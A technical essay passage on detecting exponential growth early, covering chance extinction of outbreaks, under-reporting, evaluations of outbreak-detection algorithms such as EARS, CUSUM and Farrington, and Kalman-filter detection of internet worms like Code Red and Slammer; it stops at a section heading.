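Cases come in whole numbers, and while there are only a few, the outcome depends mostly on luck. A person who infects 1.5 others on average may infect nobody, one person, or five. The delay formula for smooth growth leaves out this randomness because it uses the curve exp(rt) from the start.

### Dying out by chance

The standard model for small numbers of cases is the branching process, in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases, R on average. If that number follows a Poisson distribution with R = 1.5, the first case has a 22% chance (exp(−1.5)) of producing no new cases, which would end the process.

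It can also end later. Let q be the chance that everything descended from one case eventually dies out. This happens if the case produces no others, or produces one whose line dies out, or produces two whose lines both die out, and so on. With pₖ as the probability of producing k new cases,

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

If the number of new cases caused by each case follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the extinction probability q is the smallest solution of q = exp(R(q − 1)), which is below 1 whenever R is above 1. It can be found by starting with q = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. For R = 1.5 this gives 22%, 31%, 36%, 38% and eventually 42%. The first four values are the chances of extinction within one, two, three and four generations, so more than half of the chains that die out do so in the first generation. For R = 2 the extinction probability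 is 20%.

An outbreak that starts with n independent cases dies out only if every case's chain of transmission dies out. The probability of this is qⁿ, where q is the probability that a single case's chain dies out. With R = 1.5, an outbreak that starts with five cases dies out only about 1% of the time.

These figures assume that all cases are about equally infectious. Often a few cases cause most of the spread, and a negative binomial distribution with a small dispersion parameter k describes this. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, use k = 0.16 for SARS. With that value and R = 1.5, about 69% of cases infect nobody. Solving the same equation for both distributions gives:

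| R | Spread | Dies out from 1 case | Dies out from 5 cases | Cases needed for a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | even (Poisson) | 82% | 38% | 24 |
| 1.1 | uneven (k = 0.16) | 97% | 88% | 178 |
| 1.5 | even | 42% | 1.3% | 6 |
| 1.5 | uneven | 90% | 59% | 44 |
| 2 | even | 20% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 2 | uneven | 84% | 41% | 26 |

Under Hartfield and Alizon's basic rule, an outbreak with n cases dies out with probability (1/R)ⁿ. For one case at R = 1.5, that is 67%, compared with 42% if the number of new cases per case followed a Poisson distribution. The probability is higher because their model has a constant transmission rate and a random infectious period, which make the number of new cases per case vary more. Knowing R exactly is therefore not enough to predict whether a process will survive.

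Hartfield and Alizon (2013) define an outbreak threshold, the number of current infections above which chance extinction becomes unlikely, and find that it is of the order of 1/ln R, where R is the reproduction number. By their rule, the chance of extinction falls below 1% at about 5/ln R infections, or 12 when R = 1.5. If the dispersion parameter k is 0.16, the number is about four times as large.

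A monitor that reacts to every first case will mostly react to outbreaks that would have died out anyway, at least if spread is uneven or R is near 1. Waiting for a few dozen cases removes most of the uncertainty about whether an outbreak will die out, provided someone recognizes the cases. In the 1966 Birmingham smallpox outbreak, which began with a laboratory release, doctors did not recognize the disease until about the 45th case.

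### The outbreaks that survive

Outbreaks that survive have usually, by chance, spread faster than average at the start. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, calculate the size of this effect. In a surviving outbreak with Poisson spread, the first case infects R(1 + q) others on average, where q is the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. For R = 1.5, that average is 2.1. The excess shrinks as the outbreak grows, but estimates of R from the first few generations tend to be too high.

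Picking out an outbreak because it is large has the same effect. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, a study of the outbreak that began at Disneyland in California, therefore ignores transmission inside the park and counts only the infections that park visitors later caused. The same approach should work for any alarm, by leaving out the cases that triggered it and estimating R from the infections those cases go on to cause.

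Early luck also shifts the timing of later growth. Rohloff and Başar's *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms* compares a smooth model of the Code Red worm with a random one. In both, the worm started on one of 350,000 vulnerable machines, and the number infected at first doubled about every 50 minutes. The random runs all had nearly the same shape, but some were hours ahead of others. When the runs started with half the machines infected, they were practically identical. The two models differ mainly at the beginning, when few machines are infected, and at the end, when few are left to infect.

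Their formula for the variance shows that the timing varies mainly because of the first few infections. With i machines infected, the wait for the next infection has a mean and a standard deviation of about 1/(ri), so the first waits vary by far the most. The waits for the first ten new infections account for about 94% of the variance in the time the worm takes to reach half the machines. The standard deviation of that time is about 1.28/r, which is nearly two doubling times at any growth rate. For Code Red this is an hour and a half. The worm in this model never dies out, so the figure excludes uncertainty about whether it survives.

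A growth curve fitted later can therefore give a monitor a good estimate of r but a poor estimate of when the process began.

### When most cases go unseen

Few monitors detect every case. If each infection has a chance p of being detected, the number of infections up to and including the first detected one averages 1/p, with a standard deviation almost as large when p is small. More infections occur before that first detection is reported.

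Czuppon and colleagues applied this to the Alpha variant of the Covid virus, which British laboratories first found in a sample from 20 September 2020. They assumed that testing found a quarter of infections and that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of the positive samples, so about one infection in 95 would be identified. With R = 1.5, the number of infections grows by about 70% during the average week between infection and sampling. Multiplying 95 by 1.7 gives about 160 people infected by the time the variant is first identified. The average in their simulations was 159, with a standard deviation of 158. In one run in twenty, the variant had infected more than 476 people by then.

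The first detection came 46 days after the first infection on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5 days. Most of that variation came from which infections happened to be sampled and how long sampling took, and much less came from randomness in the spread. The date of a first report is therefore weak evidence about how fast something is growing, because an early report is more likely to reflect a lucky sample than fast growth.

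Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, repeated the exercise with the first 406 sequenced cases, a higher R of 1.9 and uneven spread. They estimated that Alpha had spread for about 30 days before the first known case, with a 95% range of 10 to 60 days, so even several hundred cases left the starting date uncertain by weeks. By the time the last of the 406 caught the virus, about 90,800 people had been infected.

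The same thing happens with computer worms. Rohloff and Başar consider a monitor that watches 15 unused internet addresses for connection attempts from infected machines. By their equations, Code Red would have infected about 22,600 machines, 6% of the vulnerable total, by the time the monitor could expect its first hit. Chance extinction is no longer a concern by then, but the detection is not early. Doubling the fraction of cases seen roughly halves the outbreak's size at first detection, so detection comes about one doubling time earlier.

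Sampling also makes a growing count jump around from day to day. Dunyak, Mohtashemi and colleagues, in *A Family of Temporal Surveillance Techniques for Detecting Increasing Outbreaks*, describe it as a dominant source of short-term variation. They added simulated outbreaks to records of flu-like illness from a medical practice in the Boston area. The added cases rose from 10% of the normal level on the first day to 100% on the seventh. A theoretically optimal test, given both the normal level and the shape of the outbreak, detected 3% of the outbreaks on day one, 12% by day three and 85% by day seven. Its false alarm probability was 2%, so it was barely better than guessing on day one.

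### Why a rise is harder to see than a decline

Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, show that incomplete and late reporting does more damage when an epidemic is growing. Suppose an agency acts when its count crosses a fixed level, and it sees a fraction ρ of infections after a delay τ. In a growing epidemic, the count crosses the level later than the true number of infections does, by

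ln(1/ρ)/r + τ

If the agency sees half of all infections and the reporting delay equals one doubling time, its count reaches a given level two doubling times after infections do. If the epidemic shrinks at the same rate, the two errors cancel, because missing half the infections makes the count fall below the level one halving time too early and the delay makes it fall one halving time too late. In 1,000 simulated Covid epidemics with random spread and reporting, the average lag was more than six times as long for growth as for decline at every level tested.

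An agency that knew ρ could lower its alarm level to match and avoid the first part of the lag. But in a new outbreak it usually doesn't know ρ, and a lower alarm level would also make it rely on smaller, noisier counts.

Small numbers also make estimates of R noisy. The variance of the best estimate of R from one round of new cases is about R/Λ, where Λ is the number of active infections, weighted by how infectious they are (Parag and Obolski, 2023, *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*). With 10 active infections and a true R of 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.39, so the estimate will often fall below 1. In a declining epidemic with 1,000 active infections and an R of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.026, so the decline is clear. A new rise usually starts from few infections, so the data are least informative when it matters most to know whether cases are growing.

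*Deciphering early-warning signals of SARS-CoV-2 elimination and resurgence from limited data* (Parag, Cowling and Donnelly, 2021) estimates that R was 1.38 (95% range 0.80 to 2.14) when Hong Kong declared an emergency on 25 January 2020, and 1.32 (0.94 to 1.78) when New Zealand introduced its first restrictions that March. Both ranges include values below 1, which would mean infections were declining, even though the estimates use data from after the decisions. If either government had waited for statistical confidence that R was above 1, it would have acted later.

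Pooling regions gives larger case counts but can hide a rise in one of them. An overall R is an average of the regional values, weighted by active infections. If one region has 1,000 active infections and an R of 0.8, and another has 20 and an R of 2, the overall R is 0.82. Parag and Obolski propose weighting each region by its own R instead, which gives 1.66 here. On data from 20 Israeli cities in 2021, their measure signaled the Delta wave 2 to 12 days before the ordinary R, depending on how much confidence the signal required, but it is slower to show that an epidemic is under control.

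### Importation

A count can also rise while R stays below 1, if cases keep arriving from outside. Each arrival starts a chain of infections that dies out after an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) cases. Suppose 10 infected travelers start arriving each week, a generation lasts a week, and R is 0.8. The weekly counts average about 10, 18, 24 and 30 over the first four weeks, and eventually level off at 50. The first few counts look like the start of exponential growth because the slowdown becomes clear only after several generations.

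If arrivals are growing, there is no slowdown. Suppose arrivals double every generation because of an epidemic elsewhere, and the local R is 0.5. If there were 20 cases in the last generation, there may now be 30 new arrivals and 10 local infections, 40 in all. The total doubles every generation as long as arrivals do. Someone who looked only at the total would estimate R = 2.

Recording where each case came from separates the two. Dividing local infections in this generation by all cases in the last one gives 10/20 = 0.5. Parag, Cowling and Donnelly use a more careful version of this calculation, which allows for varying times between infections. For Hong Kong's second wave, in March 2020, they estimate a local R of 0.41 on the day the border closed. The wave consisted largely of infected travelers and short chains of local infection, so closing the border was the right response. In New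 Zealand, ignoring where cases came from would have put estimates of R above 1 for much of a period when local R was well below 1.

Separating imported cases from local ones matters for the response as well as the diagnosis, because isolating arrivals does little to stop established local spread. The method depends on correct labels. If investigators record local infections as imported, the estimate of local R will be too low and real growth can look harmless. Sornette's timing method needs no labels but depends more on the assumed lag between events.

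### Signals before growth begins

Sometimes R starts below 1 and drifts upward, for example as vaccination rates fall. Imported cases then start longer chains of infection, before any chain can grow indefinitely. This should change the statistics of the case count before exponential growth begins, and researchers call such changes early-warning signals.

*Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, 2018) gives the theory for steady importation of cases. The mean number of infected people is proportional to 1/(1 − R) and the variance to 1/(1 − R)². As R goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the mean rises fivefold and the variance 25-fold. Fluctuations also last longer, and the correlation between readings one infectious period apart (the autocorrelation) rises from 0.61 to 0.90.

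They then tested ten signals on simulated case reports. R rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years in half the runs and stayed at 0 in the others, with about one imported case a week. They scored each signal by the chance that it shows a stronger upward trend in a random run with rising R than in a random stable run, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

Under-reporting did little harm to the mean and variance, which scored close to 100% even when reports captured only a small fraction of cases, because missing a constant share of cases preserves the trend. It did more harm to signals based on autocorrelation. These also required reporting periods at least as long as the infectious period, and did worst with weekly reports of a disease that stays infectious for a month. Skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) were unreliable.

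Clumped reporting was much more damaging. At the most extreme setting, 10 true cases with a 10% reporting rate would produce no reports 95.5% of the time and occasionally a very large number. The mean and variance still scored above 85% with weekly reports but did poorly with monthly ones. Brett and colleagues think such erratic reporting is unlikely for an emerging disease.

These results are less encouraging than the scores suggest. The mean did as well as any other statistic, so much of the warning is that the average count has been rising slowly for years. The mean and variance also rise when importation increases, but the simulations held importation constant. In the theory, autocorrelation and the ratio of variance to mean do not depend on the importation rate, so they might distinguish a rising R from rising importation, but this experiment did not test that.

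The comparison was also easy because R was 0 in the stable runs, although the results followed a similar pattern when R was 0.5. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated measles in a population of 500,000 and let R in the stable runs drift upward as long as it stayed below 1. Even with a perfect diagnostic test, the best signals scored only about 70%. They then used a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity and added other illnesses that doctors could mistake for measles. When these illnesses occurred at a steady rate, the best score stayed around 70%, even when they outnumbered measles cases seven to one. When they occurred in large epidemics, every signal scored within 5 points of 50%, the score expected from guessing.

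All of these signals also need time. They generally work better with long, frequent records, which are often unavailable, according to *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, a modeling study. The signals can also only warn of a process whose R approaches 1 from below. Brett and colleagues therefore rule out Ebola, because estimates of its R have consistently been above 1.

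## Tests of outbreak alarms on simulated data

Records of real outbreaks rarely include the exact day growth began, so researchers cannot use them to measure detection delay exactly. Instead, they add artificial cases to a series of background counts. They choose the size, shape and starting day of the added outbreak, so they know how late each alarm comes. They also run the same detector on the background alone to measure its false alarm rate.

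The background counts can be simulated or real. Simulated counts are unlimited and contain no hidden outbreaks, but they include only the kinds of noise that the researcher thought of. Real counts reflect holidays, flu seasons and reporting faults, but real outbreaks may have caused some of the apparent false alarms. Fricker (2011), in *Some methodological issues in biosurveillance*, adds that a real series is only one draw from a random process, so a detector may do well on it by luck.

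### The EARS rules

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) is a set of detection methods from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, explain that after the anthrax letters of 2001, health departments wanted alarms that could start without years of records. Three of the EARS rules need less than two weeks of data:

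- C1 subtracts the mean of the previous seven days from today's count and divides the result by the standard deviation of those seven days. It raises an alarm above 3.
- C2 does the same but leaves out the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago.
- C3 takes the C2 scores for today and the two days before, subtracts 1 from each, replaces negative results with zero and adds them up. It raises an alarm above 2.

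With C2 scores of 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 on successive days, C3 is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.3, which is enough for an alarm even though no single score was close to 3. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, point out that C1 and C2 are single-reading thresholds, although some papers call them CUSUMs.

C1 and C2 estimate the mean and standard deviation from only seven days of data. With normal, independent noise, they give a false alarm about every 65 days, compared with every 741 days if the mean and standard deviation were known.

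### How a moving baseline absorbs growth

A baseline that moves forward every day adjusts to the seasons without any modeling, but it also adjusts to an outbreak. If a process adds cases to a steady background and doubles every week, its average addition over the previous seven days is 69% of today's addition, so only 31% counts toward C1. The growth also raises the standard deviation that C1 divides by, because it makes the baseline days differ more from one another.

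Once the process is much larger than the noise, both parts of the fraction grow at the same rate and the score levels off. For smooth exponential growth, the values are:

| Doubling time | Share of today's addition in C1's baseline | C1 levels off at | Share in C2's baseline | C2 levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 4.8 | 4% | 21.5 |
| 2 days | 31% | 3.1 | 16% | 7.5 |
| 1 week | 69% | 2.1 | 56% | 3.6 |
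| 2 weeks | 82% | 2.0 | 75% | 3.2 |

When an outbreak doubles weekly, C1 therefore stays below its limit of 3, except by chance, however large the outbreak becomes. C2 crosses the limit only once the outbreak adds roughly 12 standard deviations of the noise to the count. With a fixed and accurate baseline, 3 standard deviations would be enough, so the moving baseline delays the alarm by two doublings, or two weeks.

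The baseline also stays too high after an outbreak. Salmon and colleagues ran C1 on German reports of *Salmonella* Newport from 2011. C1 gave four alarms during an outbreak caused by sprouts, but its limit then rose so high that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak straight afterwards.

### CUSUM on prediction errors

Fricker and colleagues compared the EARS rules with a CUSUM that uses a longer baseline. For each day, they fitted a straight line to the counts from the previous 56 days, adding weekday effects where the data had them. They used this fit to predict that day's count and fed the prediction error into the CUSUM.

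The researchers simulated 12 kinds of background. Six averaged 90 cases a day, with large, small or no seasonal swings and a daily noise of 10 or 30. The other six had only a few cases a day. The added outbreaks lasted 3 to 15 days, rising in a straight line to a peak and falling back the same way. For each background, the researchers set every method's threshold to give an average of one false signal per 100 days, then measured the share of outbreaks each method missed and the average delay for those it caught.

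One simulation added outbreaks that peaked at 22.5 extra cases to a background with large seasonal swings and a noise of 10. When these outbreaks lasted 15 days, the CUSUM caught nearly 80% of them, while C1 and C2 caught between 25% and 35%. Across all the backgrounds, the EARS rules generally caught fewer than 30% of outbreaks, except for the largest ones. C1 missed more of the largest outbreaks when they lasted longer, as one would expect if the outbreak cases were raising its baseline.

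The CUSUM did better partly because it used a longer baseline. With a baseline of only seven days, it did about as well as the EARS rules. Adding up evidence across readings also helped. When Fricker and colleagues applied a single-reading threshold to the same prediction errors, calculated with a 56-day baseline, the threshold missed far more outbreaks than the CUSUM did.

To get one false alarm per 100 days, C1 needed a threshold between 2.7 and 8.2, depending on the background, and C3 needed one between 3.0 and 18.2. The range for the CUSUM was only 2.9 to 4.2. A health department that uses the standard C3 threshold of 2 would therefore get false alarms more often than once every 100 days on all of these backgrounds, and much more often on some.

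### Seasonal adjustment and the Farrington method

Predictable variation, such as a seasonal cycle, adds to the noise if a detector doesn't account for it. In one background simulated by Fricker and colleagues, the expected daily count swings between 10 and 170 cases over the year, and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 10. Around the yearly average, the counts have a standard deviation of about 57. A straight line refitted daily to the last 56 days leaves prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 11. This lowers a three-standard-deviation limit from 172 cases above the expected level to 34, so an exponentially growing outbreak reaches it more than two doubling times sooner.

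Adjusting for weekday effects and a trend adds prediction error when the record is short, because the detector has to estimate them. The prediction errors are 46% larger than the underlying noise when the estimates use 14 days of data, but only 9% larger when they use 56 days.

The Farrington method, which European public health institutes use widely, adjusts for season with several years of weekly records. Unkel and colleagues describe the original version, which dates from 1996. To judge the current week, it uses only the same time of year in earlier years. With three weeks on either side and five years of records, that gives 35 past counts. It then fits a trend to the logarithm of the expected count and estimates the overdispersion φ. Past weeks with unusually high counts may have been outbreaks, so the method gives them less weight and fits the model again. It raises an alarm if the current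 count exceeds

μ · [1 + (2/3) · z · √(φμ + v) / μ]^(3/2)

where μ is the expected count, v is the variance of that estimate, and z sets the false alarm rate. The powers of 2/3 and 3/2 correct for the skewed distribution of small counts. Suppose μ is 100 with a standard error of 5, and z is 2.58, for a false alarm in about one week in 200. The limit is then 130 for Poisson noise and 158 if φ is 4.

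Angela Noufaily and colleagues published an improved version in 2012. It uses every week of the past years, with a separate seasonal level for each of ten periods, and gives less weight only to the most extreme past counts. It also leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline. A process that doubles every four weeks was about 1% of its present size 26 weeks ago, so the baseline includes almost none of its growth. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this version to daily Covid alerts in England.

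Both versions are still single-reading rules, so they should be slow to detect growth with a doubling time of many weeks, although their baselines are much better suited to it than those of C1 and C2.

### Tests on real background counts

In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added artificial outbreaks to four series of real counts from nine emergency departments around Seattle. The series averaged 60, 35, 10 and 2 visits a day. The 310 outbreaks had 5 to 50 cases each, spread over 1 to 32 days, mostly in patterns taken from historical outbreaks. Each one was added at 183 different dates. Every detection method gave one alert per 100 days on the unaltered counts.

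A regression with terms for weekday, month, holidays and trend detected 54% of the outbreaks. Two moving averages that give more weight to recent days detected 41% and 45%, and C1, C2 and C3 detected 34%, 39% and 36%. The regression tested each day separately, while the moving averages combined evidence from successive days but ignored weekdays. Jackson and colleagues think the regression may have detected more outbreaks because of its weekday terms, since all four series had strong weekly patterns.

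Even the regression was not very sensitive. On the series that averaged 35 visits a day, it detected 84% of outbreaks that doubled the count for a single day, but only 46% of those that added 20 cases in a day. All the methods missed most outbreaks that built up slowly, unless they were large relative to the background.

Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, did a similar test on two years of New York City emergency visits and got very different results for CUSUM. They set each method to flag 5% of the days without an added outbreak. The best method was Holt-Winters, a forecast that continually updates its estimates of level, trend and season. It found 19% of the outbreaks. A regression found 15%, a modified C2 found 13%, and a CUSUM of the regression's errors found less than 2%. (These overall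 figures do not fit the paper's own breakdown, in which Holt-Winters found at least 27% of outbreaks of every shape and size. CUSUM does much the worst in both.)

The contrast with Fricker and colleagues is sharp because both teams tried the same regression errors with and without a CUSUM. The CUSUM, which adds up the errors, detected many more outbreaks in the simulated data but far fewer in New York.

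### Why the rankings change

This reversal is probably due in part to the teams matching false alarms differently. Fricker and colleagues fixed the average time to a false signal and restarted a method after each one. Mathes and colleagues fixed the share of days flagged. A CUSUM that isn't restarted can stay above its threshold for days, so its false alarms come in runs. If it has one false run every 100 days and each lasts five days, it flags 5% of days. A single-reading rule that flags 5% of days independently gives a false alarm about every 20 days, so matching on days allows it five times as many separate false alarms.

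The New York background also contained real flu waves. A CUSUM accumulates the extra cases from these waves unless the regression predicts them, so it needs a higher threshold. The Fricker simulations had smooth seasons and no unplanned epidemics, so they probably overstate somewhat how well CUSUM performs.

Some studies compare detection rates without matching false alarm rates. Hutwagner and colleagues ran the EARS methods on 56,000 simulated series and found that C1, C2 and C3 detected 60%, 71% and 82% of outbreaks. They concluded that the rules do as well as methods that need years of records. But on series without outbreaks, C3 flagged 4.8% of days and C1 flagged 2.8%, so C3's higher detection rate may just reflect a more lenient limit. Their comparison of C3 with a seasonally adjusted CUSUM is more convincing, because C3 detected as many outbreaks even though the CUSUM flagged 11.3%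 of days on the same outbreak-free series.

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 methods on 231,000 simulated weekly series, using the recommended or default settings. A selection of their results shows how much the ranking depends on the measure:

| Method | Quiet weeks with an alarm | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Alarms that fell in an outbreak |
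|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 57.4% | 21.2% |
| C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 57.1% | 25.1% |
| C3 | 7.4% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 24.7% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% | 9.5% |

CUSUM detected the most outbreaks in this selection, but it also raised an alarm in 44% of quiet weeks. Independent chance alarms at that rate would detect 69% of outbreaks that last two weeks. CUSUM's default threshold was far too low for these series, so the result says little about the method itself. C3 did reasonably well over whole outbreaks but very badly in the first week, when an alarm is most useful. By contrast, *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* ranks C3 above C1 and C2 in almost all cases, on measures that include sensitivity and specificity but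 not delay.

Chance alarms inflate the detection rate when researchers count an outbreak as detected after any alarm during it. At one alert per 100 days, a detector that didn't respond to the added cases at all would still be credited with detecting about 27% of outbreaks lasting 32 days. Jackson and colleagues noticed that sensitivity rose again for their longest outbreaks and attributed this to chance. In New York, with 5% of days flagged, independent alarms would hit 54% of 15-day outbreaks. Holt-Winters detected 45% of the small outbreaks that spread from person to person, which lasted 15 to 32 days. Since real alarms cluster, the true chance rate is lower than 54%, but the 45% is still weak evidence that the method detected anything. Its results for one-day spikes are more convincing, because it detected 30% of the small ones and 95% of the large ones, while chance alarms would hit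 only about 5%.

Average delay can also be misleading if it covers only the outbreaks that a method detected. In Fricker and colleagues' tests, C1 sometimes looked a day or two faster than CUSUM, but it missed most of the outbreaks. If C1 doesn't detect an outbreak early, the cases enter its baseline and it often misses the outbreak altogether, so its average includes few slow detections. Measuring the share of all outbreaks detected by a given day avoids this problem.

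The shape of the added outbreak also affects the results, and the effect of making it longer depends on what the researchers hold constant. Fricker and colleagues kept the peak the same, so longer outbreaks had more cases and were mostly easier to detect. With a peak of 22.5, a 3-day outbreak had 45 extra cases and a 15-day one had 180. Jackson and colleagues kept the total the same, so 50 cases spread over 32 days came to fewer than two a day. One-day spikes were therefore among the easiest outbreaks to detect in their study, while Hutwagner and colleagues found them the hardest.

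Each of these simulated outbreaks has a size fixed in advance, and the added cases stop after days or weeks, so a detector that responds too late scores a miss. If growth were exponential and unchecked, almost any detector would eventually raise an alarm, and the useful measure would be the size of the process at that moment. The studies don't report this, so their results are more informative about backgrounds and false alarms than about how soon each method would detect a process that keeps doubling.

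An alarm is also less useful if someone would have noticed the outbreak anyway. Fricker simulated an emergency department with about 100 flu-like patients a day, plus a fixed daily number exposed to a biological agent. If one exposed patient in 100 had symptoms that a doctor would recognize at once, the doctor had about an even chance of detecting the outbreak before a CUSUM did. With one in 20, the doctor detected it first 90–95% of the time. The simulation favored the doctors because it assumed immediate and perfect diagnosis, but it suggests that statistical alarms help most when individual cases look ordinary. The burden of false alarms depends on how many patients they involve as well as how often they occur, since staff may have to review every patient. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* therefore counts the patients involved in each detector's false alarms.

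Across these studies, detection improves as the outbreak gets larger relative to the noise, and slow, small increases are hard to detect with any method. When Fricker and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues matched false alarms, C2 generally missed fewer outbreaks than C1, which supports leaving recent days out of the baseline. Methods that modeled weekly or seasonal patterns also performed best in both of those studies and in New York. Theory favors adding up readings to detect slow growth, but the New York result suggests that this can hurt performance when the baseline model's errors stay in the same direction for long periods.

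### A machine-learning detector

Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*, trained a machine-learning detector on German Covid counts from 2020 to 2023, without adding artificial outbreaks. A vote among three automatic methods, applied to the complete record, determined which days were labeled as part of an outbreak or a rising wave. The team used these labels both to train the detector, a rotation forest (a combination of many decision trees), and to score it on data held back from training. The detector used 21 days of counts at a time, and the team compared it with C1.

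On national data, the forest detected 92% of the labeled periods, after 1.5 days on average, while C1 detected 85%, after 4.7 days on average. But the forest flagged 20% of the unlabeled days, compared with only 1% for C1. On county data, the two methods detected about the same share of periods within five days (63% for the forest and 64% for C1), but the forest flagged 20% of the unlabeled days and C1 only 2%.

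Hicketier and colleagues conclude that models trained on their labels outperform classical detectors. Their results don't establish this for early warning, because the forest was allowed far more false alarms and, for counties, was no better at prompt detection. It was also trained on the same kind of labels used to score it. A fairer test would lower C1's limit until it flagged 20% of unlabeled days, as the forest did, and then compare their detection delays.

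## Detecting internet worms by their growth rate

Unlike those simulated outbreaks, an internet worm keeps multiplying until it runs short of machines to infect, so in the early 2000s several research teams designed alarms that test for exponential growth itself.

Two worms showed how fast such an alarm would have to be. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its doubling time as 37 minutes. SQL Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. After about three minutes it was sending 55 million probes a second, and its growth slowed because many networks had no spare capacity. Many sites blocked its traffic within an hour, but it had infected over 90% of vulnerable machines in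 the first ten minutes.

### Unused addresses as sensors

Both worms found new machines by sending probes to random addresses, many of which nobody was using. A computer that records everything sent to a block of unused addresses will therefore receive some of the probes. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so there is much less unrelated traffic than on a working network. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, calculated how long such a sensor waits on average for its first probe from one infected machine that sends ten a second:

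| Unused addresses watched | Share of all addresses | Average wait for the first probe |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 1 in 256 | 25.6 seconds |
| 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 | 1.82 hours |
| 256 | 1 in 16.8 million | 19.4 days |

During an outbreak the wait is shorter, because many infected machines are sending probes at once. A sensor with 1/256 as many addresses receives the same number of worm probes per minute eight doublings later. But it also receives less background traffic, so if the background noise is Poisson, the worm has to be only 16 times larger to stand out equally well, which takes four doublings.

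### The trend instead of the burst

In *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003) proposed "detecting the trend, not the rate". The 2005 journal version, *The monitoring and early detection of Internet worms*, changed "rate" to "burst". They expected a simple threshold on the number of probes to give too many false alarms, because background traffic also surges. A worm in its early stage grows at a constant positive rate, and they assumed that other surges do not. Their method therefore estimates the growth rate after every reading and checks whether the estimate settles down.

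The method starts from a model of the worm's growth. If Iₜ is the number of infected machines at reading t, then

Iₜ = (1 + α)Iₜ₋₁ − βIₜ₋₁²

Here α is the average number of machines that each infected machine infects between readings while nearly all targets are still uninfected. The growth rate r is ln(1 + α) per reading. The β term is negligible at first, then slows the growth as targets run out.

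The monitor doesn't see Iₜ. It sees a number of probes yₜ, which depends on the number of infected machines and on noise:

yₜ = δIₜ₋₁ + noise

where δ is the average number of probes that one infected machine sends to the watched addresses between readings. Combining the two equations gives a relationship between successive readings:

yₜ = (1 + α)yₜ₋₁ − (β/δ)yₜ₋₁² + noise

The operator can therefore estimate α by comparing each reading with the one before it. This doesn't require knowing δ, which is useful because δ depends on how fast an unknown worm sends probes.

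Zou and colleagues make the comparison with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy readings. After each reading, the filter does the following:

1. It predicts the new reading from the previous one and the current estimates of 1 + α and β/δ.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading.
3. It multiplies the difference by a factor called the gain and adds the result to the estimates.

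The gain shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the estimates jump around at first and then stabilize. If the estimate of α settles at a positive value, the monitor reports a worm. If it settles around zero, or doesn't settle for a long time, the surge has some other cause.

The invented example below uses the growth rate that Zou and colleagues assumed for Code Red, 3% a minute. Readings come every ten minutes, so the worm grows by 34% between them. Each reading is the number of probes above the normal background. One series shows a spreading worm, and the other shows a burst that starts after the first reading and stays at about 60 probes. The filter leaves out the squared term to keep the arithmetic short.

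| Reading | Probes (worm) | Estimated α | Probes (burst) | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | – | 24 | – |
| 1 | 22 | −0.08 | 58 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.43 | 66 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.18 | 51 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 71 | 0.32 | 63 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 82 | 0.24 | 70 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 121 | 0.33 | 55 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 166 | 0.35 | 61 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 215 | 0.32 | 57 | 0.01 |

After reading 3, the estimate for the worm is 0.18, so the filter predicts 47 × 1.18, or about 55, for reading 4. The actual reading is 71, which is 16 higher. In this simplified filter, the gain is the previous reading divided by the sum of the squares of all readings before the new one, here 47/5,294, or 0.0089. Multiplying 16 by 0.0089 gives 0.14, which raises the estimate to 0.32.

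At reading 2, the burst also gives an estimate of 0.32, close to the worm's true value. It takes several more readings to see that the worm's estimate is staying near a third and the burst's is falling to zero. Meanwhile, the worm grows to about 3 times its original size by reading 4 and 11 times by reading 8.

### How early the filter detects a worm

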